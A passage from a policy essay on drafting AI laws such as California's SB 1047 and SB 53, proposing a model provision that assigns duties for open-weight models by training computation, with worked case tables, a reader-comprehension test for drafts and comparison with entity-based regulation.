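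The drafter should choose cases that people argue about as examples, because readers learn nothing from easy ones. Readers may treat the examples as the limits of the rule, as about half of lay readers do with a list that follows "include". A sentence stating that the examples don't limit the rule helps in court, though probably less with the public.

A one-page table can show the main kinds of company and whether each has duties. Most people learn about a bill from summaries, and an official one would at least be available alongside the others. The table needs a date and the version of the bill it describes, and staff would have to revise it after every amendment. SB 1047 would have needed twelve tables. The law should also protect from penalties anyone who relies on the table in good faith. Without that protection, a cautious company's lawyers would ignore the table and go back to the text.

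### A model provision for open weights

The provision below combines these techniques for a law like SB 53, whose main duties are to assess risks, publish documents and report incidents. The thresholds come from SB 1047 and SB 53, but a legislature could choose others without changing the structure.

> 1. Only a frontier developer has duties under this chapter.
>
> 2. A person is a frontier developer of a model if the person:
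>
> (a) used more than 10^26 operations to train it; or
>
> (b) made it by using more than 3 × 10^25 operations to modify a model that somebody else trained, and it took more than 10^26 operations in total.
>
> 3. The operations that a person used are those of the person and its affiliates at every stage of training. The total includes everybody's operations. If the original developer's figure is not public, the total is assumed to be more than 10^26.
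>
> 4. To modify a model means to change its weights.
>
> 5. Before releasing a model, its frontier developer must assess the risks of the model, including what other people could do by modifying it.
>
> 6. After releasing a model, its frontier developer is responsible for each copy that it controls. A developer controls a copy if it has both the technical ability and the legal right to stop the copy from running.
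>
> 7. A developer does not have to stop, change or monitor a copy that it does not control. If it learns that such a copy has caused a critical safety incident, it must report the incident.
>
> 8. If somebody else becomes the frontier developer of a modified version, that person is responsible for the version and the original developer is not.
>
> 9. A person who modifies a model without becoming its frontier developer has no duties under this chapter for the modified version.
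>
> 10. A person does not become a frontier developer by storing a model, offering it for download or running it for customers.

Paragraph 6 borrows from a draft federal statute, *Artificial Intelligence Transparency and Innovation Act of 2025* (Ball, 2025). Ball is a policy analyst who had attacked SB 1047 in its first week. His term "material control" requires both the ability and the legal authority to direct a system. SB 1047 left unclear whether a developer controls a copy that a business customer runs under a contract. Under paragraph 6, the developer does if it has both a contractual right to stop the copy and a technical way to do so.

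The provision settles each case used to compare the current laws, and some others. As before, the original model took 2 × 10^26 operations to train unless the table gives another figure.

| Company | Its own operations | Total | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original developer that publishes the weights | 2 × 10^26 | 2 × 10^26 | Frontier developer, with no duty to stop strangers' copies |
| Light fine-tuner | 10^22 | Just over 2 × 10^26 | No duties |
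| Heavy fine-tuner | 8 × 10^25 | 2.8 × 10^26 | Frontier developer of its own version |
| Host of other people's models | None | 2 × 10^26 | No duties |
| Distiller of somebody else's model | 5 × 10^24 | 5 × 10^24 | No duties |
| Two sister companies that each do half the training | 1.8 × 10^26 together | 1.8 × 10^26 | Both are frontier developers |
| Light fine-tuner of a model with undisclosed computation | 10^22 | Assumed to exceed 10^26 | No duties |
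| Heavy fine-tuner of a small model (10^24) | 5 × 10^25 | 5.1 × 10^25 | No duties |

The seventh row describes Airbnb's position with Qwen. Airbnb doesn't need Alibaba's figure, because its own fine-tuning is far below the threshold in 2(b). Only a heavy fine-tuner needs the original figure, and it has to assume the worst case if nobody has published it.

The provision has a gap when a company distills its own model. If a company trains a teacher model with 2 × 10^26 operations but releases only a student trained with 5 × 10^24, the student is a new model rather than a copy, so the company has no obligations for it. Extending the provision to any model that a frontier developer trains to imitate its own frontier model would close the gap, but the provision would then need to define "imitate".

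Under paragraph 9, someone who cheaply strips the safeguards from an open model has no duties under the chapter, and the original developer can't undo the change. Ordinary criminal and liability law would still apply. People who think that isn't enough disagree with the policy, which the provision at least states clearly.

Ball's draft handles the same cases differently. Anyone who fine-tunes a model is the developer of the fine-tuned version, however little computation they use, but the heavier duties apply only above a certain size. However, a developer of a language model "designed primarily for children" must, regardless of size, publish a detailed specification of its behavior, with an archive of earlier versions. A teacher who fine-tunes a small open model to write bedtime stories and shares it would have to comply. Broad definitions that rely on narrow duties usually have this weakness,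 because a single duty without a threshold applies to developers of any size.

### A reading test for drafts

According to Sun and colleagues, a good legal definition lets a non-specialist decide from the text alone whether something falls within its scope. A legislature can test a definition by asking non-specialists to apply it.

The main sample would be 200 adults from an online panel. A second group of about 50 would be people who publish, fine-tune or host open models, because a misreading would harm them most. With 50 people the margin of error can reach about 14 percentage points, so their answers would reveal only serious problems. Ten lawyers who had no part in the bill would answer the same questions separately.

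Everyone would read the provision and the definitions it depends on, without a summary. They would then say whether the company has duties in each of six cases like those in the table, presented in random order, by choosing "yes", "no" or "the text could mean either". At least two of the right answers should be "yes", so that nobody can pass by assuming that the law applies to no one. They would also say what the original developer must do about a stranger's copy, because the 2024 dispute was as much about duties as about coverage.

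The draft would pass if, on every case, at least 160 of the 200 readers gave the intended answer and no more than 20 gave the opposite one. At 160, the legislature can be fairly confident that about three quarters or more of such readers would get the case right. A higher mark would be unrealistic, since in the experiments only 76 to 92 percent of answers agreed even on short sentences about parking and cameras. Opposite answers have their own limit because a reader who is confidently wrong will probably tell others, whereas one who is unsure may look the question up. Even a draft that 85 percent of readers understood on every case would, by chance, fall short of 160 on at least one case about one time in eight, so a narrow failure is a reason to test again before rewriting.

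When readers split, the pattern of answers suggests what to do:

| Result | Likely cause | Next step |
|---|---|---|
| The public splits but the lawyers agree | The text is hard to follow | Reorder it, add an example and retest |
| The lawyers split too | The text has two meanings | Ask legislators which they want, then rewrite |
| Everyone agrees on an answer the drafters didn't intend | The text has the wrong meaning | Change the text, or accept the policy it states |
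| Readers pass a version about bicycles but fail the one about AI | Opinions about AI are doing the work | State the limit outright; more polishing probably won't help |

Timing is the main practical difficulty. The last amendments to SB 1047 came out on August 22, 2024, and the Assembly voted six days later. An online panel can often answer within a few days, so a test would have been possible, but with little time to spare. Legislatures could limit testing to amendments that change a definition or the scope of a duty.

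California has a reason to test the counting rule on readers. In its yearly review of SB 53's definitions, the Department of Technology must consider whether people can tell that the law covers them, and the test would provide direct evidence of that.

### Scope without a model definition

Several writers would rather avoid defining models so precisely. In *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance*, a Carnegie Endowment paper, Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025) propose regulating large companies instead. Their sample clause covers anyone who spent more than $1 billion on advanced AI research and development in the previous calendar year, or plans to spend that much in the current one.

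They argue that training computation will become harder to count. Should the count include computation that generates training data, or computation lost when a run fails and restarts? Suppose a run breaks down after 6 × 10^25 operations, and the developer resumes from a copy saved at 5 × 10^25 and finishes at 9.5 × 10^25. The finished model reflects fewer than 10^26 operations, but the company has performed 1.05 × 10^26. The model provision above doesn't settle this either. The ambiguity matters only to companies near the threshold, which can afford lawyers but also have the most reason to exploit it.

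Ball and Ramakrishnan also doubt that training computation reliably indicates how dangerous a model is. OpenAI's o1-mini, released in September 2024 shortly before the SB 1047 veto, almost certainly fell below the bill's threshold, yet it could outperform many leading models at coding and mathematics.

Regulating companies would also avoid an awkward term in SB 53, which requires a new transparency report for a "substantially modified version" of a model. A covered company could instead disclose major new capabilities at regular intervals, whatever it calls its models. Ball and Ramakrishnan write that under such a regime, "nothing of legal significance turns on drawing the boundaries between different models".

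Their own definition is vague, however. Spending counts only if it is aimed at models with "adaptability or reasoning capabilities comparable to or surpassing that of typical human cognition", the sort of comparison with human intelligence that Schuett criticized. But the high threshold makes this vagueness mostly harmless, because a startup that spends $5 million on AI in total doesn't need to know which part of it counts. A spending test gives the clearest answer of any approach here to the question that worried people most in 2024, whether small open-source developers were covered.

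It does so by leaving more out. At the price implied by SB 1047's thresholds, the heavy fine-tuner would spend about $80 million on computing, far below $1 billion. Ball and Ramakrishnan concede that their approach may prove too narrow if dangerous capabilities spread to models well behind the leaders, and say they have no very good answer for regulating those models. The law would also still need a rule for copies of published weights that covered companies don't control.

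An alternative is to keep the model definition but let an agency update the number. SB 1047 would have allowed this from 2027. Under SB 53, the Department of Technology only advises the Legislature. Orrick's *California’s Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025) presents this as a guard against the law gradually reaching more developers than intended. An agency can act faster than a legislature, but Ball and Ramakrishnan point out that even an up-to-date number is a poor measure if capability stops depending mainly on training computation.

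Updating also made SB 1047 harder to read. The final text set out the definition of a covered model twice, once for the period before 2027 and once for afterwards, and did the same for fine-tuned derivatives. If the agency had adopted no regulation "governing subclauses (I) and (II)" by the deadline, the old definition would have stayed in force. Suppose the agency had updated the number for new models, in subclause (I), but not the number for fine-tuning, in subclause (II). Would the old definition have survived for both, for one or for neither? Stating each number once avoids the problem:

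> The threshold is 10^26 operations for new models and 3 × 10^25 operations for fine-tuning. From January 1, 2027, the agency may replace either number by regulation.

Every other clause can then refer to "the threshold". Readers do have to check whether the agency has changed it.

Sun and colleagues instead try to draw the line between models and systems. To decide whether something belongs to the model, they ask whether the system needs it to produce outputs, whether training changes it, and whether it usually stays fixed after release. Weights pass all three tests. A system prompt, which is a company's standing instructions to a model, belongs to the system because it is not made of trained parameters. A database that the model consults also belongs to the system.

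This boundary would help decide who is responsible for what. Sun and colleagues describe a Chinese case in which a court convicted the developers of AlienChat, a chatbot app, of producing obscene material. The court found that parts of the app had elicited the obscene output, and blamed the developers rather than the underlying model. The boundary would also show that SB 1000's drafters chose the wrong noun, since a legislature that wants to cover sites offering bare weights has to write "model". But it doesn't determine how large a model must be before anyone has duties. Sun and colleagues also limit their practical definitions to current neural networks and expect to revise them.

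Wang, Selbst and colleagues (2026) argue in *Distinguishing Task-Specific and General-Purpose AI in Regulation* that regulation should target uses and impacts. One model can write children's stories, screen job applicants and produce code, so a rule aimed at the model can be based on little besides technical measures such as computation, which they want legislators to use sparingly. Ball and Ramakrishnan reply that regulating uses also creates problems of definition. A 2025 Texas bill, HB 1709, covered AI that made a "decision" with a material effect on someone's access to jobs or services, and defined the word so broadly that a small business might have had to assess the risks of advertising a vacancy on social media. If that reading is right, avoiding the word "model" only shifted the dispute to the meaning of "decision".

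### Objections

Exact rules invite evasion. Under the model provision, a company could stop fine-tuning at 2.9 × 10^25 operations or split the work among unrelated firms. Ball and Ramakrishnan expect companies to game computation thresholds and regulators to respond with audits. Entity-based rules can be evaded too, since a company can spread its spending among subsidiaries, though courts have long experience of recognizing this. The European Commission probably keeps its one-third test "indicative" partly for this reason. A legislature could add a clause against arrangements whose main purpose is to stay under a threshold. The clause would be vague, but it would worry only people who make such arrangements, not hobbyists who fine-tune a model on bird photographs.

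Legislators sometimes agree on a phrase because each side expects to win the argument about it later. A reading test would expose the disagreement before the vote, and some bills would fail as a result. Drafters can limit the damage by confining the compromise to an openly vague standard, such as "reasonable care", and stating exactly who must comply. Probably nobody bargained for the ambiguity in "the cost of which". More specific wording can also save a compromise. In August 2026 the Assembly addressed the main objection to SB 1000's licensing rules by specifying what a provider and a licensee each had to do, and by when.

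Clear text won't stop people who want to distort it. The perjury clause in SB 1047 had one meaning, but the claim that honest mistakes could lead to jail spread anyway. Clear text does make a false claim easier to answer, and Andreessen Horowitz's lawyer conceded the main point on perjury. EFF went further with AB 1856, explaining the exemption to its own readers while still opposing the bill. EFF had asked for such relief, so it had good reason to report it. An opponent trying to make the bill look as bad as possible might have left the exemption out, but anyone could have replied by quoting one sentence.
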